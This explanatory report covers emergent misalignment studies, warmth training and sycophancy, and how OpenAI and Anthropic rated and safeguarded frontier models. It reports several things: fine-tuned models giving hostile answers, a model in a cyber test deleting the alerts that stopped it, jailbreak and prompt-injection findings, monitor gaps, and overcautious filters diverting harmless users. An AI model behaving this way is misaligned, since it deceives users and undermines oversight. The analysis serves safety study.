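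Faults can spread between uses just as skills can. Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues found a surprising example by accident. They published a first version of their study in February 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in January 2026.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, each pairing an ordinary programming request with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. One answer, to a request for philosophical thoughts, was that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" is the usual term for behaviour that departs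 from what a model's developers intend.

The 20% rate comes from a small selection of questions. On a larger set, the rate was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo misbehaved less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini misbehaved only when the researchers asked it for code.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls, training on secure code and training on insecure code presented as educational, and neither produced the effect. This suggests that flawed code alone is not enough to cause it. It also seems to matter that the examples show an assistant giving bad code to someone who has not asked for it.

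The insecure-code model refused when the researchers asked it for a napalm recipe. This should worry safety reviewers, because a common safety test is to make harmful requests and count the refusals. A model like this could do well on that test and still give dangerous answers to people who tell it they are bored.

#### A possible explanation

OpenAI reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad training data. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The effect also appeared when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers.

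To look for a cause, the team broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into separate patterns and found one that became much more active after training on bad data. In ordinary text, this pattern was strongest in quotations from morally dubious people, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers. Weakening it in the models trained on bad data reduced such answers, almost to zero for the one trained on insecure code but less for one trained on bad legal information. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), the published version of this work, calls such patterns persona features. On this account, the model learned how unscrupulous characters talk during its initial training, and the insecure code made it more likely to answer as one of them.

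This doesn't explain why the model changes more broadly instead of learning only to write bad code. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a general change fits the training data better than a narrow one and is more stable. They produced the narrow change by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A developer could perhaps use such a penalty to confine a change to one use, but would have to suspect beforehand that the change might spread.

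#### Results that limit the effect

Later researchers have mostly kept Betley's way of measuring misalignment. A model answers a few open questions several times, and a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published in November, tested this method against a much larger one. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour on about 3,200 test items outside the subject of the training. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

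shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gives deceptive answers to 50% of the items before training and 70% afterwards, the shift is 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.4.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two were the newest models, so the effect may be getting weaker, but Gemma-4-31B still had a shift of 0.425 for deception, and the researchers think Qwen's architecture may have limited how much their training method could change it. They also trained each combination only once, and some of Ministral's shift may come from a general loss of ability.

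Eight models trained on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, averaged 0.00 on Betley's original questions but had a shift of 0.18 for discrimination. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A single misalignment score would give a reviewer a fair idea of how much a model had changed, but little idea of which users would notice.

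The effect can be easy to reverse. OpenAI removed it from its insecure-code model with 120 examples of secure code, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that retraining on good data usually brought it close to zero, whatever task had caused it. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such results. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B first on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The model recovered after 40 safe examples and appeared to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which a repair only hid the fault, so models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.

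### Warmer models and wrong answers

Betley and colleagues used data that no company would knowingly put into a product, whereas *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests warmth training, which companies do on purpose.

Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer tone without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers.

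| Test | Rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues found an average increase of 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models under less favourable conditions. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and about 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer. Medical questions from unhappy people who already suspect a particular diagnosis are fairly common, though the study did not measure how common.

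The warm models would have passed much of a normal review. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well in mathematics. Only the smallest model did noticeably worse on a broad test of knowledge.

To test whether warmth, rather than retraining itself, caused the extra errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise tone. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm answers were also shorter on average, but the warm models' error rate was still 6.99 points higher after controlling for length.

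In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale (15,870 conversations) and used the original answers, with no change of tone, as a control, which Ibrahim and colleagues had not done. Three of their tests overlap with those in the table above.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Llama-3.1-8B, original / warm | Qwen3-8B, original / warm | DeepSeek-R1 (8B), original / warm |
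|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

Averaged over the nine results, training on the original answers lowered scores by 6.3 points and training on the warm ones lowered them by 5.9. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between the long, rambling conversations used for training and the short factual questions used for testing. When they trained the models on a smaller set that resembled the tests, most of the losses shrank, even with a warm tone throughout. Some losses did not shrink. For example, Llama's score for honesty under pressure fell by 23 points with warm training.

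Both teams may be right about the models they used. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, which any retraining seems to harm more. In the earlier study, too, only the smallest model lost general knowledge. The cold control used larger models, and retraining did them little harm unless it made their tone warm. The tests also differed, because Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of two of them. Running the unchanged-tone control on a large model would do most to settle the disagreement, but nobody seems to have done it.

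A developer would need to know the answer to choose between making its assistant less warm and keeping the warmth but picking better training data. Either way, a reviewer has to deal with a model whose medical answers got worse when it was retrained to improve its conversation.

### What carries over to ordinary updates

Betley and colleagues trained a model on one subject and found changes in others. In the GPT-4o update, by contrast, OpenAI's thumbs-up signal presumably came from conversations of every kind, so the model learned a general preference for pleasing people. That preference does little damage in a birthday poem but can do a lot in a conversation with someone who is losing touch with reality. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the rollback as a sign that the trade-off they found already affects real products. Their results make this plausible, but they fine-tuned models on rewritten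 answers. OpenAI attributed its problem mainly to reward signals, and only OpenAI has the data to separate the causes.

The experiments also can't measure the risk in a normal update, because companies mix many kinds of data and train in several stages, and later stages can outweigh earlier ones. In a test reported in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers added documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI partway through training. The documents affected behaviour in situations close to the ones they described, but they had less effect in less similar situations, and further reinforcement learning mattered more. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), accordingly rates the danger from emergent misalignment as low for people who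 use standard commercial models.

He considers it higher for organisations that fine-tune a model themselves or buy one already fine-tuned, because they often have one use in mind and test for that. The experiments are a good reason to test more widely after any retraining, including on subjects the change was not meant to affect. A clinic that fine-tunes a model to book appointments should also check what it tells a patient who is frightened or has already decided to stop taking her tablets.

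## GPT-5.4: a coding model's risk rating moves to the general model

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming agent. It was the first release the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning the model might remove some of the obstacles to large-scale hacking. On March 5, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model for ChatGPT and the API. The safeguards OpenAI had built with programmers in mind now also applied to people doing unrelated work, such as teachers planning lessons and accountants checking invoices.

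### How OpenAI rates a model

The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for AI abilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three categories of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

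Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. An ability is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. An ability is Critical if it creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes a bottleneck for attackers. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

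A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide its abilities. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs deeper testing, which may involve outside experts.
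3. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

The group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it, but the framework does not require the board to approve each release. The same procedure applies when OpenAI adds a major feature to an existing model that makes the earlier reports out of date.

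OpenAI also interprets the rules itself. Under the framework, OpenAI should have safeguards against a misbehaving model when it widely uses a model rated High for cybersecurity inside the company. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant only models that can also work on their own for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to which the rule could have applied.

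### The evidence for the two ratings

OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced weaknesses, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It has one main test for each skill.

In capture-the-flag puzzles, the model must break into a program and retrieve hidden text. CVE-Bench measures how consistently it can find and exploit real weaknesses in web applications without seeing their code. Cyber Range tests whether it can carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network. The company Irregular also ran its own tests on both models.

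| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating | Below High | High | High |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% | 86% |
| Cyber Range scenarios passed | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 68% | 86% | 88% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 75% | 72% | 73% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% | 48% |

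On professional capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once in 12 tries on 88% of them, while GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex.

The general model's cyber skills were therefore close to the coding model's. It scored lower on the Cyber Range because of one scenario, and the gap on CVE-Bench was about four attempts out of 102. It did better than the coding model on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks that require planning and recovery from mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11 challenges, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. Irregular may have tested the two models differently, but the result gives no reason to think GPT-5.4's cyber skills are much weaker than the coding model's.

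None of this proves that either model could carry out a severe attack. Cyber Range counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds once in 16 tries, and its networks lack the active defences of a well-protected company. OpenAI wrote that strong results on all three tests were necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. It rated both models High as a precaution because it could not rule out the ability. Some details support that caution. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alarm system and deleted the alerts.

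Outsiders can't reproduce the rating from the published scores, because the cards don't give the pass marks. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High for lack of consistency. Yet that model scored slightly higher on CVE-Bench, the consistency test, than GPT-5.4, which was rated High. The models' different ratings may be due to their Cyber Range results, or to changes in the tests between releases. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller version that scored 83% on CVE-Bench, stayed below High.

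A precautionary rating can also prove wrong. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High in biology, but decided in March 2026 that it had not reached the threshold. The company's main evidence was a randomised trial in which novices attempted a sequence of virology tasks in a real laboratory. Of those with AI models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The cybersecurity ratings are based on simulations and puzzles, with no comparable trial of what novice hackers can do with the model.

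### Safeguards on each product

Both models have the same basic layers of protection. OpenAI trained them to help with most security questions but refuse to help with tasks such as writing malware or stealing passwords. A fast classifier picks out messages about cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which assesses how dangerous they are. Accounts that are flagged repeatedly can lose access. Security professionals who verify their identity can keep access to riskier forms of help through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

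The layers work differently from product to product. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep prompts and answers. It cannot review those conversations later, which is presumably why it blocks more of them immediately.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | GPT-5.4, standard data storage | GPT-5.4, zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to high-risk use | May switch the user to a less capable model | Monitors use and acts against malicious accounts afterwards | Blocks high-risk messages unless the customer has Trusted Access |
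| Review of flagged accounts | Automated, with human review in some cases | Automated, with human review in some cases | Automated |

Codex also ran GPT-5.3-Codex in a sandbox, a sealed-off workspace with no internet access by default. GPT-5.4 can operate a computer, so OpenAI trained it to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions. Companies that build on the API can change when it asks, so two products using GPT-5.4 may differ in how much they do without asking.

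The monitoring had substantial gaps. On deliberately difficult prompts, the slower model caught 77.8% of the dangerous ones, and only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. Testers searched for 1,375 hours and found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that repeatedly get past the defences. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that its testers' findings should not block the launch, given the other layers of defence, and planned to fix the gaps afterwards. Someone who got past the monitor could still lose their account.

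That may have been a reasonable judgement, but the framework gives no standard for checking it. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this objection and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment.

### What the rating means for a teacher or an accountant

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was not meant for conversation. Its users mostly wanted working software, and the restrictions directly affected some users' work. For example, a programmer testing her own company's login page for weaknesses can look much like an attacker. But she knows what the safeguards are for and can apply for Trusted Access.

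GPT-5.4's users included people who wanted lesson plans, tax summaries and advice about headaches. A history teacher will probably never notice the hacking safeguards, but a computing teacher might if she asks how a stolen password lets an intruder spread through a school network and then asks for a working demonstration. Her purpose is harmless, but Trusted Access is mainly for security work, so she may struggle to show that she needs it.

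An accountant may face tighter restrictions than the teacher. Accountancy firms hold confidential client records, so a firm might well choose zero data retention, which would put it under the rules that block messages immediately. If the accountant asks GPT-5.4 to take apart a suspicious program attached to an invoice, the monitor might stop the answer. On an ordinary account, OpenAI would more likely just record the flag.

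A monitor also raises more false alarms per real attacker when it covers a broader group of users. Suppose, with invented rates, that it catches 78% of dangerous prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, as perhaps among programmers, about 44% of its flags are correct. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, as perhaps across ChatGPT, fewer than 1% are. The fast classifier reduces this problem by filtering out most requests, which have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

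For most teachers and accountants, then, the burden is small. But the rating does little to help them choose a model, because it does not measure whether GPT-5.4 calculates depreciation correctly or marks essays fairly.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its main general model in the summer of 2026, High in cybersecurity. Before releasing the next one, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives final ratings of Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

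To count as Critical, a model must be able to do either of the following without human guidance: find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general goal. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The evidence was mixed, because Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets in its own tests. By then, OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench and its capture-the-flag puzzles as too easy, six months after using them to rate GPT-5.4.

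The rating affected the release for everyone, so a teacher who wanted Astra for lesson plans had to wait for safeguards against attacks on browsers and power grids. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI had paused Astra a month earlier because it triggered safety protocols. OpenAI says it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new safeguards. It then released the model broadly on September 3, with stronger protection against misuse and a system that monitors for harmful actions the model takes on its own.

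OpenAI has since brought back a specialist model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it introduced on November 5 for finding and fixing security weaknesses. Security teams apply for access through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic had instead separated its users by offering one model in two versions with different safeguards. OpenAI's general models kept their hacking skills. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed on November 17 and became available that day to businesses, programmers and education customers (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists cybersecurity tests chosen to inform an assessment against the Critical threshold.

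### Does one review protect every use?

The case for rating the model itself is that attackers can choose any product that runs on it. If OpenAI had reviewed GPT-5.4 only as a chat assistant, hacking would probably have been a low priority, although the model was nearly as good at it as GPT-5.3-Codex. If the rating is based on the model's strongest ability, reviewers don't have to predict which product an attacker will pick. It also saves work. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI reused its analysis of how attackers might cause severe harm and improved the existing safeguards instead of starting again.

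This works for harms that come from a dangerous ability, but it does much less for those that come from ordinary mistakes. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.4 on HealthBench, which has 5,000 realistic conversations about health. Compared with GPT-5.2, its score fell from 63.3% to 62.6% overall and from 42.0% to 40.1% on the hardest questions, though it rose from 94.5% to 96.6% on another version of the test. OpenAI noted that GPT-5.4 asked for missing information much less often. That could matter to a woman who asks which painkiller to take and doesn't think to mention that she is pregnant.

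Under the framework, a high enough hacking score leads to a report, a panel and a decision by the chief executive, but no health score does. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Bad medical advice was already easy to find in 2021, and emotional dependence on a chatbot develops slowly. Still, if a bad answer seriously harmed one in 100,000 of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2026, that would be 9,000 people. OpenAI doesn't specify in its definition of severe harm whether separate injuries count together.

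The April 2025 version of the framework also dropped persuasion as a category. OpenAI said the risk did not meet its criteria and that it would handle it through usage rules and the Model Spec. One critic told Fortune (2025) that the decision "ignores context", since persuasion can be a grave danger to an individual child. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the decision a mistake, though a safety researcher outside OpenAI was more favourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with part of the problem but denied that this excused OpenAI. Nine days after the new version's release, OpenAI began releasing the flattering GPT-4o update. The old category might not have caught the update's fault, which was agreeing with users, because the category concerned models that could talk people into almost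 anything.

The framework is only part of OpenAI's safety work. The company also tested GPT-5.4 on bias, self-harm and long conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers health, mental health and users under 18. But OpenAI has not published a score on any of these tests that would stop a release. It also set up the HealthBench test wrongly for GPT-6 Astra and corrected the results on September 22, nineteen days after launch, so whoever approved the launch presumably had the wrong health figures.

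For GPT-5.4, OpenAI also tried a method that doesn't require a list of uses. It took a broad sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.4 write a new final answer to each, and used software to label the results. It estimated that 99.9534% of answers would comply with its harassment policy before any filtering, or about 466 violations per million answers. OpenAI said it would investigate if such a test showed a substantial decline in the most serious categories. This method comes closer than the framework to reviewing what people do with ChatGPT. But it checks for forbidden content and several kinds of deception, so it would probably miss a non-deceptive mistake in an accountant's tax calculation.

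## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with filters that passed requests in a few dangerous fields to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those filters lifted, and only users Anthropic had vetted could access it. Most people who use a general model have no interest in its dangerous skills. The arrangement addresses this difficulty, which OpenAI also faced when it rated GPT-5.4 High for cybersecurity. Three days after the release, the US government restricted both models over a cybersecurity concern, and everyone lost access, including people using Fable 5 for contracts and spreadsheets.

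### How the two versions differ

In April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave an earlier model of similar capability, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected companies that defend computer networks or maintain critical software. It hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. By June it believed its safeguards could do this if they were set to be overcautious.

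The safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation. Anthropic described later changes to them in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) and in the *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1.

| Field | Treatment at launch | Treatment by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Fable passes on attack work and much defensive work that resembles it | Fable 5.1 may look for weaknesses in source code, but still passes on attack work |
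| Biology and chemistry | Fable passes on most requests | Fable answers most everyday health and study questions, but passes on virology, toxicology and drug design |
| Distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities) | Fable passes on suspected attempts | Unchanged |
| Building advanced AI models | Fable gives less effective help, without telling the user | Fable passes on a narrow set of requests |

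Many requests in these fields are "dual use", meaning that the same answer could help either a defender or an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The sender's intent isn't always clear from a request, so Anthropic's filters also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

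At launch, if a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead. The app shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation. Companies that build on the API have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, their customers may get no answer when a request is blocked.

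The classifiers check files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's messages. A lawyer who uploads a toxicologist's report and asks for a summary might therefore get a response from Opus, even though her message doesn't mention poison.

#### When users get no notice

Anthropic promised to tell users whenever Fable passed a request to another model, but the original system card also included a safeguard that limited, without notice, how well Fable 5 helped people build advanced AI models. Willison (2026) pointed this out the day after launch in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Without a notice, a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether a safeguard or an ordinary mistake caused it. Anthropic later revised the card and changed the safeguard so that these requests went to an Opus model instead.

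Some users also reported silent switches in other fields. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, who said that Claude Code moved him to Opus at the start of nearly every session, even when he typed "Hello". The classifiers check everything the model reads, so they may have been reacting to stored material about diseases. This would not explain why the switches were silent.

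#### Thirty days of stored conversations

Anthropic also began to require that everything business customers send to models as capable as these be stored for 30 days, including what they send through other companies' cloud services. Some attacks are spread over many requests, and staff can recognise them only by looking back at earlier requests. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

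An accountancy firm that never asks about hacking or viruses would hardly notice the filters, but it had to accept the data storage to use Fable 5. OpenAI had let such customers keep zero data retention with GPT-5.4 and blocked more of their requests instead. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that safety monitoring and possible government visibility were now "adjacent concepts". Anthropic had limited how it could use the data itself, but those limits can't stop a government from lawfully demanding it.

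### What the release depended on

Anthropic tests the model's dangerous abilities on Mythos, with the filters off. It found that the filters triggered on every cybersecurity test it ran on Fable 5.1, so Opus 4.8 handled the tasks instead. It concluded that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8.

That conclusion holds only while the filters work. Before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. OpenAI's testers had found six in GPT-5.4's safeguards in a somewhat longer search. The comparison favours Anthropic, but the two groups may have differed in skill and in what they counted as a success.

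The filters also cover only a few fields, so most of an ordinary safety review is still necessary. In tests of harmful requests on subjects such as drugs, violence and eating disorders, Fable 5.1 avoided helping 94.67% of the time through the API with no standing instructions, and 99.53% on Anthropic's website. The failure rate was about 11 times higher without the website's instructions. Anthropic graded these answers strictly and left out other safeguards it normally applies. A company that builds a chat service for teenagers on Fable 5.1 gets Anthropic's protection against bioweapons automatically, but it has to write its own instructions for conversations about starving oneself.

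### What the filters cost harmless users

In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered the fallback. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse and that the filters divert 5% of all sessions. Out of a million sessions, 100 are misuse and the filters divert 50,000. Even if the filters catch all 100, misuse makes up 0.2% of the diverted sessions, and the other 49,900 are harmless. If the filters diverted only 1% of all sessions, misuse would make up at most 1% of the diverted sessions.

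Filters that divert harmless users can still be well made, because a diverted user still gets an answer from a strong model, whereas a single missed attack could do enormous damage. Some of these diversions are also deliberate, since a vaccine researcher's question may be identical to a weapon maker's. Even so, harmless users bear nearly all of the everyday burden.

Diversions aren't spread evenly across users. If the average of 5% of sessions applied at random, someone with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of at least one diversion. In practice, a wedding planner may never see one, while a virologist who used Fable 5 in June would have seen them constantly, so neither could use the average to predict their own experience.

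Anthropic also charges users for some requests that it blocks before Fable writes anything, including those in biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It says its filters make the fewest mistakes in the categories it bills for.

#### Measurements on Fable 5.1

For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic measured how often its filters block people who are defending their own software. It took cybersecurity conversations from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's had, but more than the filters for Opus 5, a less capable model released between the two. Anthropic chose stricter filters for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

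Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives some idea of what happens to work unrelated to security, which the previous test can't show. It consists of 66 long computing tasks in fields such as physics simulation, engineering design and mathematical proof. Anthropic published scores for both versions of the model, and the software blogger paddo (2026) collected them in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*.

| Model | Who can use it | Terminal-Bench 4.0 score |
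|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone | 42.0% |
| Opus 5 | Everyone | 52.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | Everyone | 55.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Vetted users | 60.9% |

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, and Anthropic attributes the 5.1-point gap between their scores to tasks on which the cybersecurity filters intervened. As paddo points out, none of the test's fields is cybersecurity, so Fable lost about 8% of its score on work that the filters were not meant to affect. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so without Anthropic's explanation the gap would be only borderline evidence of a real difference. Anthropic says it ran the test with earlier, less precise filters, so customers may have seen a smaller drop in performance. By Anthropic's figures, the released filters raise 60% fewer false alarms about cybersecurity than before.

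#### A weaker model for the riskiest requests

The fallback can also reduce safety. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, with its filters on, against instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. A malicious supplier's web page poses the same danger to an office agent. In the harder of two coding tests, the filters sent 64% of requests to a weaker model. All the successful attacks came through those requests, and none succeeded in the 2,826 cases where Fable 5.1 itself answered.

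The comparison isn't quite fair to Opus because Opus received the requests that looked most dangerous. But users get the whole combination, and its weakest part answers some of the riskiest requests. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaves slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker models answer some requests that Mythos would have refused. Reviewers who tested only the model would have missed this.

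### The suspension of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

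The order covered all access by foreigners, so blocking all cybersecurity questions would not have satisfied it. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans and people who used Fable 5 for unrelated work such as translation or teaching.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The severity of this weakness is disputed. Anthropic tested weaker models, both its own and competitors', and concluded that the weakness gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted and says the letter did not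 explain the concern.

The practical damage was probably modest. Fable 5 was three days old, so few organisations can have depended on it yet, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The same order six months after launch would have interrupted far more work. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though The Register had put the number of users at 18 to 30 million.

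#### The return

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, returned five days before Fable 5, probably because the government knew who would be using it and an order about nationality is far easier to apply to a list of American organisations than to the public.

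Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users complained in July that Fable had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

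Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and tell the government about them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
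- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

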